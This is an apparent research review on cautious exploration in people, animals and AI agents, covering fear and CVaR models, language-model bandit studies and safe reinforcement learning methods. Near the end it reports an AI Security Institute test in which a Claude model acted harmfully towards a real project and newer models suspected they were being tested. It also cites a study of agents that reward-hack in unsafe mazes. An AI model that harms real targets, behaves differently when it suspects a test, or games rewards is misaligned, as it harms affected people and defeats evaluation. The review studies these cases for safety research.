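All three accounts can produce the same cautious choice, but for different reasons. Under a constraint, the chooser rules out an option because it hasn't passed a safety test. Under a fear bias, she wants the same things as anyone else but has a built-in tendency to withdraw. With CVaR, she chooses what best serves her goal, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Mahajan and colleagues place the error in the goal for CVaR, and in how she pursues the goal for the fear bias.

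A modified jellyfish task could distinguish between them. Touching some jellyfish would earn coins, but only on trials without a shock, and the experimenter could change the coin reward without changing the shocks.

| Change to the task | Constraint | Fear bias | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| More coins for a jellyfish that often shocks when touched | still avoids it | touches it more | little change if α is no larger than the chance of a shock |
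| A jellyfish that shocks less when touched | touches it | pulls back too often | touches it |
| Predictable shocks become unpredictable again | avoids jellyfish that no longer pass the test | pulls back more | depends on how bad the worst cases now look |

The second row gives the clearest test, because neither a constraint on shocks nor a focus on the worst cases gives anyone a reason to choose the action that causes more shocks. Mahajan and colleagues' experiment already included such a jellyfish, but the direct measures didn't show the expected mistakes. A larger experiment could test for them again, using a measure that separates fearful withdrawals from random ones. Response times would also help, since the fear model predicts slow approaches and fast withdrawals, while CVaR by itself makes no prediction about speed.

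To separate a low α from pessimistic beliefs, researchers need a danger that is real but mild. Someone could meet a jellyfish hundreds of times, with a constant 10% chance of a weak shock, until she knew the odds. By then she should behave like everyone else if she had only started out too pessimistic, but she should still avoid the jellyfish if she cares mostly about the worst cases. A harmless object wouldn't work for this test, because once an animal is sure that nothing bad will happen, the worst cases are no worse than the rest. Mahajan and Seymour add that pessimism can also be about one's own ability to escape later, and list separating this from CVaR as an open problem.

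### When caution prevents learning

The timid mice show how caution can sustain itself. They made only short visits, so they learned little about whether long ones were safe. Each visit also reduced their curiosity. By the time their fear had fallen a little, the object was no longer interesting enough to justify even the smaller danger, so they visited less often and learned even more slowly.

This slowdown may not be permanent. In Shen and Dayan's model, curiosity returns and all the evidence indicates safety, so even the most timid mouse should eventually approach confidently. The experiment was too short to test this prediction.

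In the fear model, the expected punishment F falls whenever the learner visits a place and nothing bad happens, so the push to withdraw fades even if ω is fixed. But if the learner stays away, it gets no new results from that place and F doesn't change. A flexible weight doesn't help if the learner tracks its surprises separately for each place, because the weight for a place it avoids never falls either. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in chronic pain, when a person keeps avoiding a movement and so never finds out that it has stopped hurting. They propose helping patients to recognise what they can control, so that their fear adjusts more easily, but they haven't tested this.

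However, avoidance can be sensible when the harm is permanent, because learning the risk by trial means being exposed to it. To be 95% sure that the chance of harm is below 1% per try, a person with no other information needs about 300 tries without an accident. If the chance really is 1%, she has a 95% chance of being harmed during those tries.

An explorer can do better with other sources of information. SafeOpt tries options at the edge of the known safe set and uses the results to judge similar options. Shen and Dayan expect that forcing an animal to stay near a harmless object would speed up its learning. They also suggest that cautious animals could learn by watching bolder ones. A timid mouse that sees another spend several minutes beside the object learns something about long visits that it can't learn from its own short ones.

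## How do artificial agents explore, and how do they compare with people?

An artificial agent is a program that chooses actions, and it can explore both during training and later, when it is put to use. During training, it tries actions, and an algorithm uses the results to adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, so the agent can learn only from what has happened so far in the current task. An agent that explored a lot during training can still explore very little in use.

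### Exploration during training

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely. It can't do this for an action the program never tries, so training needs variety. The simplest source of variety is random sampling. A program learning a video game might use epsilon-greedy choice. A language model, which writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, can write several different answers to the same question. Engineers sometimes add a small reward, called an entropy bonus, for keeping the probabilities spread out. The entropy bonus is closer to random than to directed exploration.

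Random sampling works badly when rewards are rare. If a program has to make ten correct moves in a row, with four options each time, random play succeeds about once in a million attempts. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploration with Foundation Models* that the usual methods often need millions of interactions to solve such problems.

One remedy is to reward the program for novelty. A simple version adds c/√n to the reward for reaching a situation the program has already reached n times, where c sets the size of the bonus. The bonus shrinks at the same rate as a standard error, so it works much like an upper confidence bound. Other versions reward surprise, but this can make a program keep returning to anything unpredictable, such as the random region in Modirshanechi and colleagues' maze. Rewarding progress in learning avoids this problem because a program can't get better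 at predicting pure chance.

Some engineers now ask a language model which goals would be interesting to pursue, assuming it has absorbed people's sense of what is interesting. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, tested this assumption with a game about brewing potions. Players chose which of six potions to attempt and had to discover the recipes. The 175 people gradually learned to make a range of potions, and their approaches varied widely. Most of the five models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, either kept making one potion they had already mastered or performed poorly. Separate runs of the same model were much alike. Asking models to reason first helped only a little.

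### What a higher temperature does

At each step, a language model scores every possible next token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Users can often set the temperature of this softmax, which works like τ in the softmax rule for bandits, except that the scores describe which text should come next rather than estimate reward.

Suppose a model must answer "1" or "2" to choose a machine. At a temperature of 1, it gives "1" a probability of 98% and "2" a probability of 1.9%. The remaining 0.1% is spread equally over 100 tokens that are not valid answers. Raising the temperature to 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. The model then answers "1" 69% of the time and "2" 9.5% of the time, and it gives an invalid answer 22% of the time.

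Raising the temperature gives machine 2 the same boost whether the model has never tried it or has tried it fifty times, and it boosts invalid answers even more. It also can't reverse which of two answers is more likely, and that reversal is the sign of directed exploration in a two-armed bandit. If a model does favour uncertain options, that preference must already be in the probabilities it computes from the history of the game. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, temperature also varies the wording of that reasoning, but it still doesn't favour the less-known option.

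*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), a position paper, goes further and argues that current language-model agents explore only by changing how they sample from a fixed distribution. It would reserve "curiosity" for systems that model what they are investigating, improve that model as they act, and use it to choose their next action. That standard is reasonable, but some models do respond to what they don't know, at least in simple games.

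### People and models on the same bandits

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, gave language models two bandit tasks that people had already played. One was a version of Gershman's two-armed bandit with ten choices per game, which 45 people had played. The other was the restless bandit, with 300 choices among four machines whose payoffs drifted, which the 31 men in Chakroun and colleagues' study had played.

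Zhang and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Three were basic models, which they tested with prompts to answer immediately and with prompts to think out loud. The other three were thinking models, trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers could vary how much thinking two of these did.

The table shows the fitted information bonus in the two-armed task (in standard errors) and how many points each player lost compared with always choosing the best machine.

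| Player | Bonus, two machines | Points lost per game, two machines | Points lost, four machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.1 | 11.3 | 1,509 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.3 | 13.5 | 3,599 |
| GPT-4o-mini, thinking out loud | 0.1 | 12.7 | 2,473 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.1 | 11.0 | 3,686 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking out loud | 1.7 | 15.7 | 1,504 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.2 | 10.9 | 3,089 |
| DeepSeek-V3, thinking out loud | 2.6 | 16.6 | 1,678 |
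| o3-mini, less thinking | 1.2 | 11.9 | 3,064 |
| o3-mini, more thinking | 2.6 | 14.1 | 1,804 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 0.4 | 19.7 | 2,551 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 1.1 | 15.7 | 1,551 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6 | 14.0 | 1,532 |

With two machines, uncertainty had little effect on the basic models' choices when they answered immediately. Thinking before answering raised the uncertainty bonus in every comparison, and several models favored uncertain options more strongly than people did.

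Part of this bonus may come from simply trying each machine once. Zhang and colleagues also simulated a greedy program that did this and then always chose the machine that looked better. Over 300 choices, its fitted bonus was 3.3, even though uncertainty had no effect on its choices after the first two. A model that has learned only to try everything once could therefore look like a strong directed explorer.

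Seeking uncertainty didn't always improve scores. In three of the five comparisons, thinking made models lose more points in the short games. Trying both machines just once loses a player 11.3 points on average, and after that the machine that looks better is better about 90% of the time. A player who gets a high reward from the first machine can do better by never trying the other. But in the four-armed task, every model lost fewer points with thinking, and the best models did about as well as people.

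It is less clear how the models explored in the four-armed task. Every model had a negative fitted bonus for uncertainty, between −2.5 and −10.5, while people had a bonus of 0.9. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models failed to direct their exploration effectively. But a standard upper confidence bound algorithm, which adds a bonus for uncertainty by design, had a fitted bonus of −10. The algorithm treats payouts as fixed, so its uncertainty stays low for a machine it played often long ago. The fitted model assumes that payouts drift, so it treats the same machine as uncertain. A language model that did not account for the drift could appear to avoid uncertainty for the same reason.

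The human figure also depends on including a term for the habit of repeating the last choice. Without that term, it falls from 0.9 to 0.2, which is not clearly different from zero. Witte and colleagues even found that people avoided uncertainty in this kind of bandit task.

Runs of the same model also varied much less than people did. In the two-armed task, the bonus had a standard deviation of 0.85 across people but at most 0.5 across runs of the same model, and usually far less. Repeated runs of one model are therefore a poor substitute for a sample of people. The prompt told each model that it was "a real human agent", so some of the similarity to people could be imitation.

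### Rigid choices

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model. Each model chose which of two planets to search for gold, without any reasoning, and could answer with only one token, X or Y. It made 100 choices per run, with 200 runs for each setting.

When both planets gave a reward 25% of the time, people in an earlier experiment divided their choices about evenly between them. At a temperature of zero, the models chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs. They nearly always started with planet X, and they switched after only 3% to 9% of unrewarded choices. Staying with one planet did not lower the expected reward here because the two were equally good, but this could only be learned by trying both.

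In another condition, X paid 75% of the time and Y 25%. At a temperature of zero, the models chose X at least 95% of the time, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini collected 73 and 74 rewards on average. This is weak evidence of how well they learned, because they also tended to choose X first, and a program that always chose X would have averaged 75. Separating learning from a preference for X would require a condition in which Y was better.

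Wang and colleagues also raised the temperature to 2. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek remained rigid when one planet was better. Gemini switched after 51% of its losses but also after 32% of its wins. It chose the better planet only 65% of the time, down from 98%, and its rewards fell from 74 to 50. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop in rewards to invalid answers, but only about 2% of answers were invalid. Choosing the better planet 65% of the time would by itself reduce the expected rewards to about 58, so most of the drop came from noisier choices.

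These models seem to have ignored uncertainty, but the only evidence is their reluctance to check the other planet. The fitted model had no term for uncertainty, so it couldn't measure an information bonus. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tried low, normal and high temperatures on their basic models and found no systematic change in how the models explored. A higher temperature can therefore change little or make choices worse, but neither experiment found that it made models choose the options they knew least about.

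### Labels and minus signs

A bandit algorithm receives only numbers, but a language model also receives the names of the options. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested whether the names matter, using OLMo-3.1-32B, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The models chose among three options worth 75, 50 and 25 points. In the main comparison, each option always gave the same number of points, so a player could learn all three values by trying each option once.

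Some options had random names such as "f4tjo5", while others had names such as "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". The names matched the payouts in some games and were swapped in others, so that "Highest" paid least. Austin and colleagues scored each model from 0, for always choosing the best option, to 1, for always choosing the worst. An upper confidence bound algorithm scored 0.15.

| Model, recommending clothes | Names match payouts | Random names | Names swapped |
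|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

OLMo chose the worst option every time when its name was "Highest". Such names had little effect on Gemini, but its score rose to 0.56 when realistic descriptions of clothes pointed to the wrong option. Warning the models that names could mislead helped somewhat, but not consistently. Sasso and colleagues had found that older models were also sensitive to wording. For example, GPT-4 explored bandits better when its instructions mentioned finding out which arm was best.

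The models also explored much more when every payout was negative. Austin and colleagues traced this to the first payout. They gave each model a single value between −2 and 2 and recorded whether it then tried another option. For OLMo and Qwen, the chance of switching jumped when the value fell below zero. Gemini showed a weak effect, and only with the realistic clothing descriptions.

Austin and colleagues suggest that the text models were trained on leads them to expect rewards on a certain scale. Krueger and colleagues gave a similar explanation for people, in which someone who expects about zero from an untried option sees it as better than options that have produced losses, even with no interest in learning.

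With meaningful names and positive payouts, OLMo and Qwen mostly ignored uncertainty, since they left some options untried even though choosing an option once would have revealed its payout. The results with negative payouts don't show that the models sought uncertainty, because Austin and colleagues counted how many options each model tried, and that count can't separate directed from random exploration. Each condition also had only ten runs.

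### Training a model on bandits

Training can make a model better at bandits without making it explore more persistently. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights on bandits with five machines. Their most successful method rewarded the model whenever it made the same choice as an upper confidence bound algorithm. They tested the larger model on 64 games of 300 choices each.

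| Player | Chose the best machine | Chose the best-looking machine | Gave up on the best machine by choice 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63% | 65% | 0 of 64 games |
| After training | 86% | 97% | 6 of 64 |
| Upper confidence bound | 81% | 95% | 3 of 64 |
| Greedy rule | 72% | 98% | 16 of 64 |

The trained model earned slightly more than the upper confidence bound algorithm it was copying. But in six of the 64 games, it never chose the best machine in the second half. This happened in three games for the algorithm and in none for the untrained model. Chance could easily explain the difference between the trained model and the algorithm, but the difference between the trained and untrained models is more convincing.

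The model's written reasoning helps to explain these failures. The teacher added this bonus to each machine's average:

C·√( ln(t) / N )

where t is the number of choices so far, N is how often the player has tried that machine, and C is a constant. In 98% of cases, the trained model instead described a bonus of

C·√( ln(N + 1) / N )

With C at 0.5, the teacher's bonus for a machine tried twice grows from 0.54 at choice 10 to 0.84 at choice 300, so the teacher eventually tries a neglected machine again. The model's bonus stays at 0.37 until the model tries the machine again, so two unlucky results can lead the model to avoid a good machine for the rest of the game.

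Chen and colleagues think the model took a shortcut. Late in a game, the teacher mostly chooses the machine that looks best, so a model can earn most of the training reward by doing the same. The trained model favored uncertain machines early in a game but tended to ignore uncertainty later. During training it had sampled thousands of choices in varied bandits, which taught it to settle on a machine quickly.

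### Newer models choosing experiments

The models in these bandit studies are older or smaller than the best available in late 2026. Tests of newer models have mostly used simulated laboratory work, where there are far too many options to list.

In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5. The models chose batches of experiments from seven real datasets, such as one on chemical reactions, and saw the results of each batch before choosing the next. Akke and colleagues estimated how uncertain the result of each possible experiment was using Gaussian process regression, which SafeOpt also uses.

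The models avoided uncertainty, choosing well-understood experiments more often than any of the statistical methods did, although 92% of their written reasoning mentioned exploring. When models reasoned without extra tools, stating a stronger intention to explore was not associated with choosing more unusual experiments. Giving the models a tool that reported uncertainty helped only partly. Removing earlier results from the prompt restored exploration, which suggests that models choose experiments similar to the examples in their prompt.

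However, the statistical method is generally least certain about experiments unlike those already done, so a model that chooses experiments similar to earlier examples will seem to avoid uncertainty, whatever the reason for its choices. A model with some knowledge of chemistry may also be uncertain about different experiments than the statistical method is.

In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) studied when models try something new and when they repeat a test. Each model had 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates and was scored only on its final pick. The simulation rejected most candidates as unusable. The models used little or no reasoning. The table compares them with a simple scripted rule that mostly tried small changes to its best candidate so far. The best possible pick was worth 8.76 on both landscapes.

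| Player | Artificial data: repeat tests | Artificial data: final pick | Protein data: repeat tests | Protein data: final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Scripted rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

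Repeating a test can reduce uncertainty about a promising candidate. But Opus, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek still used half to nearly all of their measurements on repeats when the readings were exact and they could learn nothing from a second test. Showing them a summary of their results, including standard errors, changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points. So these three models weren't choosing tests to reduce uncertainty. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated tests too rarely and often chose its winner after a single lucky reading.

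Giving the models a list of untried candidates reduced the repeats and greatly improved Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's choices on the protein data. These two models seem to have kept testing the same candidates because they couldn't think of good new ones. An ordinary bandit task can't reveal this problem because it lists every option. GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest model in the test, came closest to a sensible balance. It also chose slightly better than the scripted rule on the protein data, though Karim and Keon consider that lead uncertain.

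### Other comparisons with people

Neither laboratory test included human players. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), 46 people and a wide range of models, including GPT-5, looked for the one button out of four that usually turned red. They could test buttons 2 to 15 times before answering. People found the right button 61% of the time, about as often as the best models. Letting models reason at length helped them interpret evidence much more than it helped them gather it, and every model was worse than people at gathering evidence. But the best strategy in this game was to keep testing the button most likely to be right, so the result doesn't mean people sought uncertainty more than the models did.

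*Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests agents in unfamiliar environments, reports that people try more varied strategies, while agents more often reuse what has worked. By contrast, *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) describes an experiment by Lan Pan and colleagues in which most models did worse than people at open-ended exploration, partly because they relied too heavily on uncertainty. How language models explore depends on the model, how much it reasons, how the prompt describes the options and whether the model has to invent them.

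### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar environments that an agent must learn by acting in them. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard test setup and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

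These scores are strong evidence that a current agent can discover how an unfamiliar world works and use what it learns. Bandit tests of older models therefore no longer support a general claim that language models can't explore. The gap between 70.3% and 100% shows that performance also depends on the software around the model.

The scores are a poor measure of caution, because a wrong move in a game does no lasting harm. Two agents could solve an environment with the same score even if one presses an unknown button to see what happens and the other first looks for signs of what the button does. The careful agent could even score lower if checking used up moves. In a factory or on a company's computers, the less careful agent might break something before it learned anything. To measure caution, a test would have to include harmful actions and record how often the agent takes them while still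 learning.

### Do agents respond to stakes?

Bandit tasks offer little evidence on this question. A person who loses points usually earns less money, but for a language model a lost point is only a number in the prompt. Austin and colleagues found that the size of a reward had no consistent effect on exploration. Whether the reward was positive or negative did have an effect, but this probably came from the models' expectations.

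The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has more direct evidence, though not from an exploration experiment. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), it reports on a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had behaved harmfully towards a real software project. The institute replayed the scenario and told the model its target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not make the model behave harmfully less often. But when the institute asked the model about such conduct separately, it often said the conduct would be harmful.

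The model could therefore recognise the harm in a conversation without avoiding it during a task. The stakes may have had too little influence on its actions, or it may not have believed the statement, since a model that thinks it is in a simulation may see no real stakes. Newer Claude models behaved harmfully less often but said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell whether they had become more careful or only more suspicious of the test.

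## Which human findings could guide cautious exploration in machines?

Mahajan and Seymour argue that engineers have worked out in detail what a safe agent should aim for, while animals are better examples of how to explore without getting hurt. They suggest that machines could borrow a separate memory for punishment, caution that depends on uncertainty, and useful knowledge from the start. They base this design argument on other researchers' results and report no new experiment.

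A human finding is a good guide for a machine if it passes three tests. It should hold up in people across more than one task and more than one method of analysis. The reason it helps people should not depend on human biology, such as a limited memory. It should also have already helped an artificial agent. An idea that fails the first test may still be good engineering, but the human data don't support it.

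| Candidate | Holds up in people? | Reason independent of biology? | Has helped an artificial agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value information by how often it can still be used | yes, for group averages | yes | yes, in simple bandits |
| Replace random actions with chosen tests as possible harm grows | little evidence | yes | yes, given a safe starting point |
| Keep a record of harm that later rewards can't overwrite | partly | mostly | yes, in simulated robots |
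| Let caution fall as uncertainty falls | weak evidence | only if the uncertainty is about harm | in small simulated mazes |
| Start from safe knowledge, including others' mistakes | fairly well | yes | yes, but less in changed settings |

### Information that an agent can use again

On average, people are more willing to try a less-known option when they have more choices left to make, although the tasks measure individuals poorly. This makes sense because a better option is worth more when it can be used more times. Suppose a test uses up 30 points and has a 20% chance of revealing an option that yields 5 points more per use. The test gains an average of 1 point for each remaining use, so it is worthwhile only if more than 30 uses remain. If it also has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 2,000 points, the expected loss rises to 50 points and the agent needs more than 50 uses. This calculation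 applies only to harm that can be measured in points. It cannot justify a test that could kill someone, however many uses remain.

Language-model agents often act before they know enough about a new environment. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave such agents up to 100 steps to explore three kinds of simulated environment, including a household, with no task to complete. They scored each agent on how much it discovered from a prepared list of places, objects and possible actions. The same small model then attempted tasks using what each agent had found, so only the quality of the exploration differed.

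Agents trained only to complete tasks often stopped exploring early or kept returning to the same few things. When Ye and colleagues alternated between rewarding discoveries and rewarding completed tasks during training, the agents discovered more and did better on later tasks.

These results support exploring before acting, but they don't directly test the human finding, because the exploration budget didn't depend on how many tasks would follow. An agent that took this horizon into account would explore longer before a hundred tasks than before one. The training also rewarded discoveries without penalizing damage, so it would encourage an agent to try every action, including harmful ones.

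### Chosen tests instead of random actions

Suppose an agent has ten possible actions, one of them harmful, and uses epsilon-greedy choice with random picks 1% of the time. Over 10,000 decisions it makes about 100 random picks, and about ten of them land on the harmful action. Its chance of never picking the harmful action is about 1 in 22,000. Learning doesn't reduce this risk, because the random picks ignore what the agent has learned. A softmax agent would rarely repeat an action once it had learned that the result was terrible, but it might have to take the action once to learn that.

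Making random picks a hundred times rarer reduces the expected number of accidents to 0.1. It also reduces the expected number of random tries of each safe action to 0.1, so the agent learns much less.

A stricter rule allows only actions that the agent has evidence are safe. Suppose an agent has ten possible actions and starts with evidence that four are safe. Of the other six, five are also safe and one is harmful, but the agent doesn't know this. The rule prevents it from taking the harmful action, but also from trying the other five safe ones.

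The exclusion rule can lose points. Suppose the best of the four known actions earns 50 points and one of the five unknown ones earns 60. An agent that picks at random 1% of the time first tries the better action after about 1,000 decisions on average. If one try is enough to recognise it, the agent earns an extra 10 points on about 9,000 decisions, or 90,000 points in all, but it also has ten accidents. The exclusion rule is therefore better only if each accident loses the agent more than about 9,000 points.

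The agent can do better still if it can test an action without taking it, for example in a simulator. Suppose it tests all six unknown actions, each test deducts 100 points, and the simulator wrongly marks the harmful action as safe 5% of the time. When that happens, the agent takes the harmful action once, recognises the harm and stops.

| Rule | Expected accidents in 10,000 decisions | Extra points, before counting accidents |
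|---|---|---|
| Random picks 1% of the time | 10 | about 90,000 |
| Random picks 0.01% of the time | 0.1 | about 4,800 |
| Only actions known to be safe | 0 | 0 |
| Simulator tests first | 0.05 | about 99,400 |

These figures leave out the points lost while trying worse actions. The advantage of testing also depends on a simulator that takes little compute and usually identifies the harmful action correctly.

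Engineers already use methods that exclude unsafe actions and methods that choose informative tests. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes limits that must hold at every step, such as the maximum turning force in a robot's joints. Exceeding such a limit even once can permanently damage the robot, so some systems check each proposed action and adjust it if it would break the limit. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that pick the test that should reduce uncertainty most, though this can require a lot of computation.

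Some evidence suggests that general encouragement to explore doesn't make language-model agents safer. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights on text versions of small mazes designed to test safety. The models quickly settled on a strategy that earned some reward, before they found a safer one. Neither prompts to explore nor changes to the entropy bonus fixed this. But in two of the four training mazes, the reward left out part of what safety required, so better exploration might not have been enough there.

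There is little evidence that people replace random choices with chosen tests as the possible harm grows. When a bad result could end the round, people in Schulz and colleagues' experiments preferred options that were probably safe, but they did little to find out which others were safe. When people faced losses, their choices became noisier in one experiment but not clearly so in another. Neither result shows people switching to chosen tests. The case for having machines do so rests on the arithmetic and on engineering.

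### A record of harm that rewards can't erase

An agent that combines rewards and punishments into one score can learn to accept harm as part of a good plan. Suppose a robot earns 5 points for reaching a goal and loses 0.5 for hitting a wall, and each step of delay makes the goal worth 1% less. A 10-step route with a collision at the start is worth about 4.0 points and a collision-free 25-step route about 3.9, so the robot will take the first route and hit the wall every time.

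A method called MaxPain instead keeps two sets of estimates. One learner estimates future rewards, assuming that the robot will choose the best actions from then on. The other estimates future punishments, assuming that the robot will choose the worst ones, so places where a collision would be easy get bad scores. The robot combines both sets of estimates to choose its actions. Because the punishment estimates don't include rewards, later rewards can't erase them.

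Jiexin Wang and colleagues extended this method to robots that navigate mazes with a camera and a laser range finder. According to Mahajan and Seymour, learning early to avoid pain helped these robots reach their goals later.

*Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Uchibe, 2026) presents the newest version. In earlier versions, the two learners worked mostly separately and were combined only when the robot chose an action. In the new one, each learner also takes account of the actions the other favours. Wang and Uchibe compared four programs in three simulated mazes, with five training runs each, using the rewards from the example above.

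All four programs learned to reach the goal. DQN, a standard program with a single score, took the longest routes and had the most collisions. The earlier program with separate learners reduced collisions quickly, but its collision rate was erratic in the hardest maze. The new version learned slightly more slowly at first but then had a steadier collision rate.

This is reasonable support for separate records, but they may not be necessary. Another program with a single score also had substantially fewer collisions than DQN. It averaged over the possible next actions instead of assuming the best one. The comparison also somewhat favours the new version, because Wang and Uchibe tuned its settings in these experiments but took the other programs' settings from earlier work.

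A separate record of harm also needs enough data. A robot that is good at avoiding walls rarely hits one, so its punishment learner has few collisions to learn from. Wang and Uchibe therefore keep two stores of past experience, one for each learner. In a simpler grid world, when the two learners influenced each other strongly, agents with one shared store often reverted to risky short cuts, while agents with separate stores did not.

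Even if rewards can't erase the record, they can still outweigh it when the robot makes a choice. One remedy is to give harm a price that changes during training. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the usual rule:

new price = old price + step size × (measured harm − permitted harm)

If the limit is 5, the measured harm is 7 and the step size is 0.1, the penalty for each unit of harm rises by 0.2. It keeps rising until the agent brings its average harm within the limit. A larger reward may therefore delay safe behaviour, but it can't permanently keep the agent's average harm above the limit.

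The evidence that people have a separate system for learning about punishment is mixed. Researchers have long studied separate punishment learning in the brain, but, as Mahajan and colleagues accept, people's behaviour may not require a separate system. The brain may also keep punishment separate partly because a nerve cell can't fire at a negative rate. Software doesn't have that limit, but the concern that later gains will hide an early injury still applies to it.

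### Should caution fall as uncertainty falls?

In Mahajan and colleagues' model, surprises strengthen fear, so an agent is most careful when it knows least. In one of their simulated mazes, which had three routes that differed in how painful they were, raising a fixed weight on fear to 0.7 made the agent safer. Above 0.7, the agent could take more steps and also suffer more pain, because trying to stay on painless squares delayed it in reaching the goal and it sometimes slipped onto painful squares along the way. A weight that adjusts itself could avoid this problem.

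McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) took almost the opposite approach in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their program, ORAC, explores most boldly where its estimates are most uncertain. While exploring, it adds a bonus for uncertainty to each action's estimated reward and subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from its estimated harm. It measures harm as the average over the worst cases (CVaR).

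Suppose an action's estimated harm is 6, with a standard error of 2, and the limit is 5. With an allowance of two standard errors, ORAC subtracts 4 from the estimate, which gives 2, so it may try the action. A rule that excludes any action not yet shown to be safe would add 4 instead, which gives 10, so the action would be excluded.

McCarthy and colleagues tested ORAC in a maze with two routes to a goal. The short route crossed a square that caused 2 units of harm, or 20 if a guard was there. The long route always caused 4. Average harm over the worst 5% of cases had to stay within 5 units. A guard was present 15% of the time, so the short route caused only 4.7 units on average but 20 in the worst cases, and a cautious agent should have learned to take the long one.

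| Chance of a guard | Standard cautious program found the long route | ORAC found the long route |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 |
| 10% | 3 of 10 runs | 8 of 10 |

The standard program could get stuck and take neither route, which McCarthy and colleagues attribute to its overestimating the harm on the long route. They also report that ORAC learned in fewer steps, but they counted every failed run as 500,000 steps. At the 15% setting, their figures imply that successful runs took about 180,000 steps with the standard program and 230,000 with ORAC, so ORAC's benefit there was that it failed less often.

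The gains were smaller in other tests. In a simulated task of reaching a goal past obstacles, ORAC earned 32.8 points at the stricter setting and the standard program earned 32.1, and both caused the same average harm. In a harder task with moving obstacles, ORAC again earned slightly more, but both programs exceeded the limit of 10 in the worst cases (12.7 for ORAC and 11.4 for the standard program). In a simulated building with power cuts, ORAC earned more than the standard program and stayed within the limit.

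How boldly an agent should explore at first depends on whether its early mistakes have real consequences. A crash in a simulator wastes only computer time, so an agent there can treat uncertain actions as promising until it has tried them. McCarthy and colleagues say that ORAC does not guarantee safety while it explores and aims only for safe behaviour afterwards. An agent learning among people can't postpone safety in this way. Designers could let an agent explore boldly in simulation and then have it start carefully in the real world.

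Designers should also avoid treating a drop in uncertainty as evidence that an action is safe. Suppose an agent first estimates an action's harm at 4, with a standard error of 3, and after more tests estimates it at 9, with a standard error of 0.5. The agent is now much less uncertain, but only because it has learned that the action is harmful. This need not cause trouble in Mahajan and colleagues' model, because the ordinary learner still counts punishments when fear fades. But a program that relaxed its safety limit whenever uncertainty fell would wrongly relax it here. A safer rule compares the limit with the estimate plus two standard errors. That sum is 10 both before and after the tests, so a limit of 5 would exclude the action each time.

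Mahajan and Seymour describe an engineering method that makes an action less attractive the more its results differ from what the agent expected. An agent using this method will keep avoiding an action whose results always vary, even after learning that none of them are harmful.

The human evidence settles little here, because the jellyfish experiment supported the idea only through model fits. Abir and colleagues found that people avoid uncertainty when it is highest, but they attribute this to limited mental capacity, a reason that would not apply to a program with a perfect memory.

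### Starting with knowledge of what is dangerous

Nobody can learn from their own fatal mistakes, so some knowledge of danger has to come from elsewhere. Animals have innate fears, including a fear of new things that works like a low starting value for anything unfamiliar. They can also learn by watching others. Engineers often give artificial agents demonstrations by a teacher, so the agents need much less random trial and error at the start.

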